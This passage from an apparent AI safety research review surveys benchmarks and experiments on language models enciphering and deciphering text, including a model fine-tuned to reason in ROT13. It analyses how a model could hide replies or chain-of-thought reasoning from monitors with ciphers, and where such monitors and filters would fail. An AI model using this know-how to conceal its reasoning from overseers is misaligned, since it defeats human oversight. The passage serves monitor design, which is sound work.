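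Names were difficult for both chat and reasoning models. Models also replaced words with synonyms, which letter-by-letter decoding cannot produce, so they had evidently decoded part of the text and guessed the rest from context. To test this, Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable plaintexts. Claude's score on these fell from 59.17% to 25.08%, and o1-mini's from 24.25% to 5.83%. Scores also dropped when the researchers enciphered digits as well as letters. Guessing works worst on names, quantities and unusual terms, which secret messages often depend on.

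### Near misses and gibberish

A second benchmark helps answer the question that exact matching leaves open. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) took 501 texts, including news headlines, legal and medical sentences, famous quotations and passages of Shakespeare, and transformed each in nine ways to make 4,509 problems. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Mistral 7B and o4-mini, which is the only reasoning model in the group.

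Besides exact matches, they measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn the model's answer into the plaintext. A score of 1 means the two are identical. Random guesses scored about 0.19 because even wrong answers share some letters with the plaintext by chance. The table gives the share of exact matches followed by the similarity, for prompts with one worked example of each method. Rail Fence is a zigzag transposition, here over three rows, and Playfair enciphers letters in pairs.

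| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar, shift of 3 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.98 |
| Atbash | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.17 / 0.66 | 0.28 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.99 |
| Morse code | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.98 |
| Rail Fence | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.01 / 0.28 | 0.00 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.31 |
| Vigenère | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.03 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 0.22 | 0.03 / 0.28 |
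| Playfair | 0.00 / 0.19 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.12 | 0.00 / 0.18 |

GPT-4o mini got only 58% of the Caesar cipher texts exactly right, but its average similarity was 0.93, so its failures were mostly near misses. On Vigenère, its answers were close to gibberish. Its 3% of exact matches there may not reflect any skill, since Mistral 7B also scored 3% on Vigenère but only 1% on the far easier Caesar cipher.

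The test set-up made the harder ciphers more difficult. Maskey and colleagues capped each answer at 1,536 tokens, and their longer texts ran to about 300 characters, so a model that wrote out its working for every letter could easily reach the cap before it finished. Ciphertext also takes more tokens than plaintext. With GPT-4's tokenizer, a Caesar text took 2.48 times as many tokens as its plaintext, and a Morse text took 6.90 times as many. Models still did well on Morse, which Maskey and colleagues attribute to how often it appears in training data.

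Two of the nine methods were modern encryption, and every model scored close to zero on both. Failure is expected for AES, the standard cipher for protecting computer data, when the model doesn't have the key. The RSA result is more informative because the version Maskey and colleagues used can be attacked without the key. RSA is secure only with very large numbers, and in their toy version every ciphertext number is below 3,233. That leaves room for only one character at a time, so the same character always becomes the same number. The result is effectively a simple substitution cipher with an arbitrary alphabet, which is vulnerable to frequency analysis. No model decoded more than about 1% of these texts, though nothing in the numbers would have prompted a model to treat them as a substitution cipher.

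The models' wrong answers on the easier ciphers were often in fluent English. GPT-4o mini decoded a Caesar text about "patients with hypertension" as "patience with your expectations" and got the rest of the sentence right. Gemini turned "Success is the sum of small efforts" into "uvwxyz is the sum of small efforts". Accuracy also varied with how familiar the plaintext was. Without examples, GPT-4o decoded 34% of the famous quotations exactly across the nine methods, but 16% of the social media posts.

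A monitor that relies on a language model to decode suspicious text has the same weakness. If the model decodes a sensitive word as a harmless one of similar shape, the resulting sentence may look innocent. An ordinary program that reverses the cipher doesn't have this problem, because it works on the letters without predicting what the text should say.

### Substitution with an unknown alphabet

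ROT13, Atbash and the Caesar shift of three are well known, so a model may have learned their letter tables from training text. Random substitution alphabets remove that advantage. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) used them to study how well models can learn a new language from materials in a prompt. They took ten languages, including German, Turkish, Hindi and Vietnamese, and consistently replaced each letter with another. They gave each result an invented name and presented it to the models as an unknown language. Their main model was GPT-5.1, and they also tested the small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

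The method works only if models can't decipher the text, so Bafna and colleagues tested whether they could. Models failed to undo the cipher even when given explicit step-by-step instructions to decipher the text first and then translate it. When the prompt contained only the text and a request to translate it into English, the output was almost unrelated to the original.

The ciphertexts in Bafna and colleagues' test contained enough information to identify the key. The researchers shuffled vowels among vowels and consonants among consonants, which allows fewer keys than an unrestricted substitution would. A language with five vowels and 21 consonants has 5! × 21! possible alphabets, or about 72 bits of key. At the redundancy of English, that gives a unicity distance of about 23 letters, and the test passages were whole paragraphs. A standard solving program could probably have found many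 of the keys. The models' failure therefore reflects the difficulty of searching for a key.

*RASHID* still gives little evidence of how well GPT-5.1 could break ciphers with time and tools. In the main experiments, the prompts presented the text as a language to learn, which would steer a model away from looking for a cipher. The texts were also in languages other than English.

Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) had more success with a slightly newer model. In *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a case study of old postcards written mostly in simple substitution, they used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to transcribe the images and then decipher the text. GPT-5.2 handled most of the tasks with acceptable quality. But Antal and colleagues chose typical examples from their collection, and the model did not have to recognise that the text was a cipher. Both differences made success more likely, so the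 two results don't contradict each other.

### Writing in cipher

Both 2025 benchmarks tested decoding, but a model using a cipher to get text past an output monitor has to encode. The rules are equally simple in both directions, so a model that can shift each letter back by 3 should be able to shift it forward by 3. For ROT13 and Atbash, encoding and decoding are the same operation.

But guessing helps more with decoding than with encoding. A model that decodes is writing English, so it can use its knowledge of English to fill in a letter that it failed to work out. A model that encodes has to write strings such as "wudlq", where the previous letters give almost no hint of the next, so it can't correct mistakes in the same way. Encoding should therefore be harder than decoding for the same cipher and model, at least when the plaintext is predictable.

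*RASHID* provides some indirect support. Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a dictionary, sample translations and grammar notes for each disguised language. These materials improved its translations into English but did little to improve those into the disguised languages. A language model graded the translations on a scale where a single critical error results in the worst possible score. With all the materials, 11.9% of the translations into English scored better than that, compared with 1% of those into the disguised languages.

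That gap doesn't cleanly measure enciphering skill, because GPT-5.1 had to compose sentences in a language it treated as unknown, with its own vocabulary and grammar. A model with a key only has to swap letters in a sentence it can already write. A direct test would give the model a plaintext, a method and a key, and compare its ciphertext with a program's output.

Vigenère conceals text better than a Caesar cipher, which a monitor can easily break, but a single dropped letter garbles the rest of a Vigenère message. An occasional mistake in a Caesar text does little harm.

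### The historical ciphers of 2026

Reports from the autumn of 2026 describe models that can do much more than those in the 2025 benchmarks. In one widely reported case, Carter Church, an engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher a letter from 1809. Napoleon had ordered his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to send it to Marshal Marmont. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP story, describes the letter as two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters giving the positions of French and allied troops.

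According to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, Church gave the model one prompt and one image, and it finished six hours later. The image was a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French army journal. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) points out that the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists.

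Church told AFP that he needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period, and that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". He then consulted Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the result. Tomokiyo said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. Some used GPT-6 Astra and others Anthropic models.

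A second case involved five encrypted messages that Walter Koehler, a German agent in the United States, sent in February 1944. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) reports that Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old security researcher, solved all five with GPT-6 Astra and other models. He found a message in the archives of the US Coast Guard that resembled one of the five. Comparing the two texts led him and the models to the encryption method, which took its key from passages in an 1893 Dutch prayer book.

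*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026), written for the testing company Vals AI, gives the most detailed account. The Distich is a pair of lines, each with 32 numbers, at the end of a book that Sir Thomas Urquhart published in 1653. Earlier solvers had tried frequency analysis and various substitutions. Claude Fable 5.1 found that the book has 32 numbered sections just before the cipher. Each number picks a word from the section matching its position in the line, and the first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. The model took 44 minutes and used 176,000 tokens, and Jaff did not intervene.

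These solutions are easier to trust than most unsupported claims by a model. Church called his own solution "mechanically testable" because a wrong key has essentially no chance of producing coherent and historically consistent text. Shannon's theory supports him in general. At 3.2 bits per letter, the 64 letters of the Distich have about 205 bits of redundancy. Even if the model had tried a billion wrong rules (about 30 bits), the chance that one of them would produce sensible English would be negligible.

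The argument is weaker for individual words. If a symbol occurs only once in a letter, the solver can give it any value that fits the sentence, and no other line will contradict the choice. A model good at plausible guessing may fill such gaps without signalling any doubt. Claude Fable 5.1 did signal doubt on a longer Urquhart cipher of 285 numbers. It read all but nine letters, reported that those nine made no sense, and listed 44 positions where the right word was one to three places away from the one the cipher indicated.

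Questions about the documents can also remain after the decoding. The security expert Bruce Schneier linked on his blog to Jaff's account, and some of his readers asked whether the Distich appears in the original 1653 edition. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) commented that AI does well at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing.

### Why solved ciphers are a poor measure of skill

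People seldom mention the ciphers that a model fails to solve, so the autumn cases show some successes but not how many attempts were made. Jaff is an exception. He reported that he had spent months trying to get models to solve an important cipher, and that no other frontier model he tried had produced a verified solution. He also told Claude Fable 5.1 to avoid ciphers that might have several plausible answers, and steered it away from the hardest ones, including the unsolved fourth part of Kryptos, a sculpture at CIA headquarters. He doubted that the model could solve that part in a reasonable time.

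Tomokiyo's list comes closer to providing a total against which to count solutions, because he drew it up before the new models arrived. Solutions to most of its ciphers are strong evidence of an advance, but nobody knows how many attempts each one took. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant material to help AI.

An unsolved cipher also isn't always difficult. Church told AFP that many ciphers go unattended because historians have more important problems. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Another Historic Cipher Falls to AI* (2026) quotes Church's write-up: "a patient specialist could have done this in 1970".

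In each case, people and outside material also contributed, in varying amounts. Bozbulut found the Coast Guard message that made the comparison possible. Jaff chose the type of problem and encouraged the model by pointing it to earlier successes. Claude Fable 5.1 had the text of Urquhart's books and could not have made sense of the numbers without them.

The cases are also better evidence about monitors than about evasion, because a monitor has to break an unknown cipher, while a model that hides its output already has the key. If GPT-6 Astra can solve a Napoleonic military cipher from a blurry scan, a monitor built on a similar model could probably break a keyword cipher in a chatbot's reply. The obstacle is compute, since Claude Fable 5.1 used 176,000 tokens to recover 64 letters. A developer could use that many tokens on a few suspicious replies but not on every one. An ordinary reply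 in simple substitution should take far fewer, since the monitor wouldn't have to find the key in a 17th-century book.

### What code tools change

The 2025 benchmarks scored the text that models wrote in answer to a prompt. An agent with a code tool can instead use a program to encode or decode the text. A Vigenère program takes a few lines in any common programming language, and it tracks the position in the keyword as reliably over a thousand letters as over ten. If a model has the method and the key, and can write and run the program correctly, its own accuracy with letters no longer matters. Scores such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.91% on Vigenère therefore understate what an agent built on the same model could have done.

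Tools help with codebreaking too. A program can subtract a plaintext from its ciphertext, try every Caesar shift, or test a whole dictionary of keywords and rank the results by how closely they resemble English. The model only has to choose a method and recognise a sensible answer. Jaff reproduces Claude Fable 5.1's own summary of its work on the longer Urquhart cipher. According to that summary, the model wrote one script to divide the book into pages and another to check all 285 positions. It also sent a subagent, a second copy working under its direction, to look for page images in online libraries.

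That summary also shows that tools leave a record, which is a disadvantage for an agent trying to hide a message. The scripts have names, and the model saved the output of its checks to a file. When an agent uses a program to encipher or decipher a message, the plaintext normally appears in the record of its actions, as the program's input or output. A monitor that reviews tool calls could therefore read the message without breaking any cipher, but one that sees only the final reply would miss it.

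Code execution therefore matters more when a user requests enciphered output than when a model conceals its own reasoning. A user who asks for a long answer in Vigenère would get a much more accurate one from a model with a code tool, and the developer would have to check the tool's record as well as the reply. A model concealing its reasoning gains little from the tool, because each thought would appear in the record in plain English before it was enciphered. The model has to apply the cipher unaided in its chain of thought while also solving the problem.

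## Controlled experiments: why familiar ciphers are easier

Benchmarks such as CipherBank compare ciphers that differ in both difficulty and familiarity. Vigenère takes more work per letter than ROT13, but it also probably appears much less often in training data, so either could explain a low score. Researchers can separate the two with Caesar shifts, because all 25 follow the same rule but some are far more common on the web than others.

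### One rule, 25 shifts

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, estimated how often each shift appears in C4, a large collection of web text. Three shifts stood out: 13, which forums use to hide spoilers; 3, which Caesar used; and 1, the simplest example for a tutorial. A shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, enciphered with each of the 25 shifts. The prompt stated the shift and included one solved example, so the models only had to apply the rule. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

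Difficulty can't explain this pattern. GPT-4 scored 2% on a shift of 2, which should be no harder than a shift of 3. The frequency of each shift in the C4 web corpus explains most of the pattern, though GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, the most common shift there. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents from C4. Models may also learn more from tutorials than from forum posts, because tutorials usually print the plaintext beside the ciphertext.

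A second experiment kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The letter-by-letter task is identical in both cases. McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | answer) × P(answer)

If a model had mastered the cipher, the first factor on the right would be zero for every answer except the correct one, so it wouldn't matter how common the answer was. A model with an imperfect grasp of the cipher gives several answers some probability and tends to choose the most ordinary sentence. When the researchers put "otters" where a reader would expect "others", GPT-4 wrote "others".

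On rare shifts, the ciphertext had very little influence on GPT-4's answers. With a shift of 10, the answers were on average 68.4 single-character edits away from the plaintext, compared with 3.4 for a shift of 13. Some answers on rare shifts were famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Near misses therefore don't explain the low scores on these shifts.

### Enciphering is harder than deciphering

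The same study tested enciphering directly. GPT-4 correctly enciphered only 21% of ordinary sentences in ROT13 but deciphered 51%, even though the two operations are identical.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) found an even wider gap in GPT-4o, which they tested in December 2024. They used 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. The table gives the percentage of texts that GPT-4o got exactly right when it could write out its working.

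| Shift | Deciphering English | Enciphering English | Deciphering nonsense | Enciphering nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 64 | 28 | 4 |
| 6 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 9 | 68 | 0 | 32 | 4 |

Part of the gap arises because GPT-4o wrote out the letter substitutions when it deciphered but went straight to the answer when it enciphered. Its advantage with the shift of 3 also disappeared on nonsense words. If it had simply known that letter table better than the others, it should have kept the advantage. Musawi and Lu infer that it had memorised the enciphered forms of particular English words.

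In another version of the test, GPT-4o saw 50 worked examples and had to give only the answer. With shifts of 6, 9 and 12, it deciphered 24% of the English texts perfectly and enciphered 8% perfectly. Yet its average character error rate, the number of edits needed to correct the output divided by the length of the text, was higher for deciphering (58%) than for enciphering (40%). This is probably because guessing words helps with deciphering but does little for enciphering. A correct guess fixes the whole word, but a wrong one produces a different word, which can add several character errors.

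GPT-4o also stated the rule much more reliably than it applied it. When Musawi and Lu asked it for the full substitution table as well as the answer, the table was almost always right, but with a shift of 6, only 10% of its answers on English texts were correct.

### Reasoning one letter at a time

McCoy and colleagues had mostly asked models for immediate answers. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested what happens when a model writes out its steps. They used seven-letter strings in five bands of probability, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and enciphered them with all 25 shifts. They prompted the model to decode one letter per line and then write the whole word. They mainly tested GPT-4, but Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

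GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it did not write out the steps. Writing them out raised its average accuracy to 32%. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on a version of the task that used numbers instead of letters, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle.

Three separate factors affected GPT-4's accuracy with letters. The first was the number of steps. Accuracy fell as the shift k grew from 1 to 12 but recovered towards 25, because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so each letter takes min(k, 26 − k) steps. The second was memory. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most steps but is the most common shift. The third was the probability of the answer. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 of 100 strings in the most likely band and 26 of 100 in the least likely.

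To measure these effects together, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model of the odds of a correct answer:

log odds = b₀ + b₁ log P(input) + b₂ log P(answer) + b₃ (frequency of k) + b₄ k + b₅ min(k, 26 − k)

Every factor except the probability of the input had a significant effect. The number of steps should not have mattered if GPT-4 had been relying on memory alone, and no factor should have mattered if it had been following the rule perfectly. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that it was reasoning, but noisily. Some of the noise was systematic. With shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved a letter the right number of places in the wrong direction.

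GPT-4's written steps poorly predicted whether its final answer would be correct. With a shift of 13 and likely strings, 55 of its 70 correct answers followed steps that contained an error. With a shift of 4 and unlikely strings, the steps were right 21 times, but GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer in 14 of those cases.

GPT-4 still had to write out the steps to be accurate. When the prompt told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell back to roughly the level without any working. To encipher a reply accurately, a model with this limitation has to write out the letters first, where a chain-of-thought monitor can read them.

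### What reasoning models changed

GPT-4 is now an old model, so its results explain where the difficulty came from but are weak evidence of what current models can do. The first sign of change was o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview version of o1. With ordinary sentences, o1 did about as well on a shift of 12 as on a shift of 13, but the gap between the two shifts returned with less likely sentences. Accuracy on the shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

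The preview also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare shift than on the common one, even where its accuracy was the same. In those cases, the unfamiliar cipher only required extra reasoning, which a developer can pay for.

By the summer of 2026, several models could follow unfamiliar rules almost without error, at least on single words. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *GardenBench*, included ten cipher problems in a set of tests that they ran repeatedly in August. Each problem stated a rule and asked for one decoded word, without tools. Some rules changed the shift with the letter's position. Others were affine ciphers, which multiply the letter's number before adding to it:

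c = ap + b (mod 26)

A Caesar cipher is the case where a = 1. Some target words were deliberately misspelled, so a model that guessed the ordinary spelling would fail.

GPT-5.5 got every problem right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both versions of DeepSeek V4 scored 99%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 85%. Among smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini scored 11% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2%. Claude Fable 5 scored only 15%, but Cummins-Mburu and colleagues marked any answer with extra text as wrong and noticed that Anthropic's models often added their reasoning. That probably explains much of Fable's low score, since the next version solved a 17th-century cipher. Ten problems are also too few to rank the leading models.

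### Letters inside tokens

Language models find rules about letters awkward because they process text as tokens, which often contain several letters. Still, when McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, both scored above 99%. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a token's initial representation doesn't fully encode its letters, especially those after the first, and that the model reconstructs them in its middle and later layers. The paper concludes that spelling is a learned task, and that success at it may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks such as spelling backwards.

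Models also convert in the opposite direction, from characters to words. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when researchers split ordinary text into single characters, models reassemble the words internally and work with those. This helps models read damaged English, but a cipher requires them to keep the letters separate.

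Ciphertext is also harder to write because it takes more tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives an example in which the same passage takes 128 tokens in English and 294 in a Caesar cipher, so a model writing the cipher has to get more than twice as many tokens right.

### Ciphers as a kind of language

A model could write in cipher by treating it as a foreign language. In the 2025 workshop paper *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues looked for signs of this inside small open models. They used ten enciphering methods, including ROT13, Vigenère, Morse code and Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. For each method, the models had to encipher 15 common words, each given once as the word itself and once as a definition, for a total of 30 prompts.

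Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B scored zero on seven of the ten methods, though many of their answers were off by only one or two characters. Qwen 3 8B got at least one answer right on each method. GPT-5, included for comparison, got 29 or 30 out of 30 on every method, including Vigenère. The prompts told the models not to reason before answering, but GPT-5 may have done so without showing it.

Gross and colleagues then used the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into the token that the model would produce if it stopped there. When Llama turned "water" into "w4t3r", the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24, broke into pieces at layer 28 and took its Leetspeak form only in the last two layers. Other correct answers mostly followed the same order, which earlier research also found in translation between human languages. An exception was Base64 in Gemma, where the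 English word never appeared.

To compare ciphers with languages, the researchers averaged the internal representations of 45 prompts for each of the ten methods and 16 human languages. In two Llama models, the ciphers clustered together, apart from German, French, Spanish and Japanese. Less common languages such as Amharic and Inupiaq were closer to the ciphers, particularly ROT13.

A steering test produced a similar overlap. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations, here the difference between the activations for ROT13 text and for its English translation. Adding this vector while Llama 3.1 8B answered ordinary questions made it reply in languages including Welsh, Swahili, Somali and Lithuanian. Vectors for shifts of 7 and 21 often produced the more familiar ROT13 or shift of 3 instead.

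This evidence is weak. Steering worked only on the Llama models. Weak vectors had little effect on Qwen and Gemma, and strong ones made them produce mostly random text. The vector also contains whatever distinguishes English from anything else, so steering the model away from English might be enough to produce Welsh. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the steering test, got none of the 30 ROT13 prompts right, so its ROT13 direction may represent what such text looks like more than how to write it.

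### Small slips in long messages

Testing a model on single words can make it seem more reliable than it would be on a real message. The table applies p^N, which assumes that errors are independent, to a text of 134 letters, the average length of the texts Li and colleagues used, and to a longer reply.

| Accuracy per letter | Average errors in 134 letters | 134 letters perfect | 1,000 letters perfect |
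|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 4 | 2% | almost never |
| 99% | 1.3 | 26% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 0.13 | 87% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 97% to 99.9% accuracy per letter thus raises the exact-match score from 2% to 87%, so a sudden jump on a benchmark can come from steady progress in per-letter accuracy. For the same reason, accuracy on single words overstates accuracy on longer messages. If the *GardenBench* words average seven letters, a model that gets 99% of them right would produce a perfect 134-letter message about 82% of the time.

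Real errors are not independent. Across Musawi and Lu's tests on English words, GPT-4o got the first character right 87% of the time, the second 75% and the third 65%. If errors come in bursts, more messages will be perfect than the formula predicts for the same average accuracy, and the rest will contain more errors.

A message with one or two wrong letters is often good enough, since most readers could correct them from context. Musawi and Lu asked DeepSeek-R1 five times to encipher the nonsense words "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. All five answers were wrong, but four only had two neighbouring letters swapped, and the fifth had one wrong letter. The recipient would hardly have noticed such errors in English words. The recipient can even recover from a dropped letter in a Vigenère text by restarting the keyword from a different letter, and a four-letter keyword has only four possible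 starting positions.

Readers can't use context to correct a wrong digit or a misspelled unfamiliar name. A plausible but wrong word does more damage than a spelling mistake because readers have no reason to check it.

### Recall or rule-following

The results have two possible explanations. Models may recall common ciphers from training and have little general skill, or they may be able to follow any stated rule but make mistakes along the way. If models depend on recall, better models will do well on ciphers covered in their training text but will still fail on a freshly scrambled alphabet. If they follow rules, accuracy on new ciphers will rise as mistakes become rarer, and will depend on the length of the message and the number of steps per letter.

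GPT-4's immediate answers fit the first reading closely. If it had been applying a general rule, its accuracy on a shift of 2 should have been close to its accuracy on shifts of 1 and 3. When it wrote out its steps, both readings were partly right. The results for o1 and *GardenBench* support the second reading more, because affine and position-dependent rules are rare on the web and the misspelled words prevent guessing.

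There is also evidence that models can learn an invented substitution from the prompt. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaced some tokens in ordinary language tasks with unrelated ones. Models did better when the replacement was consistent and reversible than when it was not. They could not have memorised these substitutions, so they must have learned something from the examples.

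Developers now train models on large numbers of artificial puzzles, so affine ciphers may be familiar to models too. This could support the recall reading, but enough varied practice can also produce a general method. *ALICE* (2025) describes a small neural network that learned to solve simple substitution ciphers without the key. After training on 1,000 different ciphers, it did poorly on new ones. With about 1,500, its accuracy on new ones was close to perfect, although it had seen only about 4 in every 10²⁴ possible ciphers. Networks trained on fewer ciphers learned their own examples quickly, which suggests memorisation. The threshold for a general language model could be very different from that of this specialised network, but models may rely on recall only until they have trained on enough varied examples.

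For short messages, the rule-following interpretation fits current leading models better. Long messages are less certain, especially when enciphered without tools or written working, because none of these experiments tested that on a recent model. For monitor designers, the safe assumption is now that a model can apply any cipher rule in its prompt. A filter that tried all 25 Caesar shifts would have caught every shift cipher GPT-4 could write in 2023, but it would miss a scrambled alphabet, which such a model can also use.

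## Reasoning in cipher: experiments and observations of frontier models

The tests described so far gave a model a finished text and asked it to change the letters. A model that reasons in cipher must instead work out each step, write it in cipher, and then use the ciphertext to work out the next one. Few published studies test this directly. Most of the evidence on leading models concerns related abilities, such as following instructions about the form of their reasoning.

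### Why ciphered reasoning is harder than translation

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. In English, the reasoning steps are Sally Ride, California and Sacramento. In ROT13, they are "Fnyyl Evqr", "Pnyvsbeavn" and "Fnpenzragb". To get from the state to its capital, the model has to use "Pnyvsbeavn" as it would use "California", so the ciphertext has to serve as the working memory that Korbak and colleagues describe.

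Mistakes can do more damage in ciphered reasoning than in translation, because the model relies on what it has already written. If it gets a letter wrong, it may misread that step and get the rest wrong, whereas a wrong letter in an enciphered message affects only the person who reads it. The model also can't write out the plain letters as it works, because a monitor could then read the message. In Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy's experiments, GPT-4 shifted letters accurately only if it wrote each one out.

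In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "encoded" when the answer depends on a scheme in the text that goes beyond its normal meaning. In "internalised reasoning", the model does the work in its activations while writing something else. In "post-hoc reasoning", it already has the answer and writes a justification. A model could write a page of ROT13 and give a correct answer in any of these three cases.

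To distinguish them, Liu and colleagues change the chain of thought and measure how the probability of the model's original answer changes. Their necessity score removes the reasoning altogether:

necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability of the answer with the reasoning and p₀ the probability without it. If removing the reasoning cuts the probability from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91. A score near zero means the reasoning made little difference. For a second, similar score, the reasoning is replaced with text of the same length from an unrelated task, to check whether the content matters. For a third, GPT-4o mini rewords the reasoning. Rewording should do little harm to ordinary reasoning, but it destroys information that depends on particular words or punctuation.

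The formula can give a high score to a model that hardly needs its reasoning if the model is almost certain of its answer. If the probability falls only from 99.9% to 90%, the necessity score is 0.98, higher than in the first example. The scores are therefore more useful for tracking one model over time, as Liu and colleagues do, than for judging a model from a single figure.

The researchers tested the scores on versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, that they had trained to show each kind of reasoning. For encoded reasoning, they used a fixed codebook to replace the numerals and key terms in 5,000 worked solutions for each of three puzzles. They chose puzzles that another small model solved less than 20% of the time without written reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it, so solving them probably depended heavily on the written steps. The scores distinguished the three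 kinds of reasoning, though the signs appeared at different points in training.

The rewording test works better for codes hidden in readable text than for ROT13, because the rewording model has to understand a text to preserve its meaning. To check whether a model is using text in an open cipher, a researcher could instead replace the enciphered "California" with an enciphered "Texas" and see whether the answer changes from Sacramento to Austin.

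### A model trained to reason in ROT13

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, built a model that wrote its whole chain of thought in ROT13 and its answers in English. They had first tried prompting existing models to do this. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models failed to produce legible ROT13 reasoning, even for a question as simple as the capital of Hawaii and even with a letter table in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded, but the researchers couldn't study its activations because Anthropic doesn't release its weights.

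They therefore fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model with 70 billion weights, by training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. To make the examples, they collected the model's responses to prompts from a public set of chat conversations, then used a program to convert the reasoning in each response to ROT13 and left the rest in English. Training on the resulting 85,500 samples took about 25 hours on five high-end chips, which a developer or a well-funded outsider could easily afford.

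The test had 50 questions about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. Each required the model to identify the person and then the state. The decoded reasoning named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time, and the model's final answer was correct 72% of the time. The reasoning often contained spelling mistakes, so Fang and Marks accepted near matches for the names. The first two percentages correspond to 36 and 41 out of 49, which suggests that the researchers left out one of the 50 transcripts.

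The model named the state more often than the person, even though the person comes first. This may be partly because full names are longer than most state names and leave more room for spelling mistakes. On some questions, a model could also skip the person, for example by associating the novel *Carrie* with Maine without naming Stephen King.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 45 of the questions, and at least eight of the expected answers in the answer key are wrong. The key lists Oregon as Ken Kesey's birthplace, but he was born in Colorado. It also lists New York twice for Elizabeth Blackwell, who was born in Bristol, England. A model with no factual errors could match the key on at most 42 questions, so the 72% probably understates how well the tested model reasoned, unless it made the same errors.

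A more serious problem is that Fang and Marks don't report how the model did on these questions when it reasoned in English or answered immediately. A model of this size may know many of the answers without writing anything. They found that a correct final answer depended more on a close match to the state's name than to the person's, as one would expect if the model was reading the state back from its own ciphertext. But a model that was unsure of the state might both garble its name and get the capital wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can write coherent ROT13 reasoning and usually answer correctly afterwards, but it provides weaker evidence that the model used the ciphertext to reach its answers.

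### How the logit lens works

Fang and Marks then asked whether an overseer could recover the reasoning without knowing the cipher. Their main tool was the logit lens, which Gross and colleagues also used in their study of small models.

Each layer of a transformer updates the activations at every token position. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights converts them into one score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the model normally chooses a likely token. The logit lens applies this last conversion to an earlier layer:

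p(layer ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

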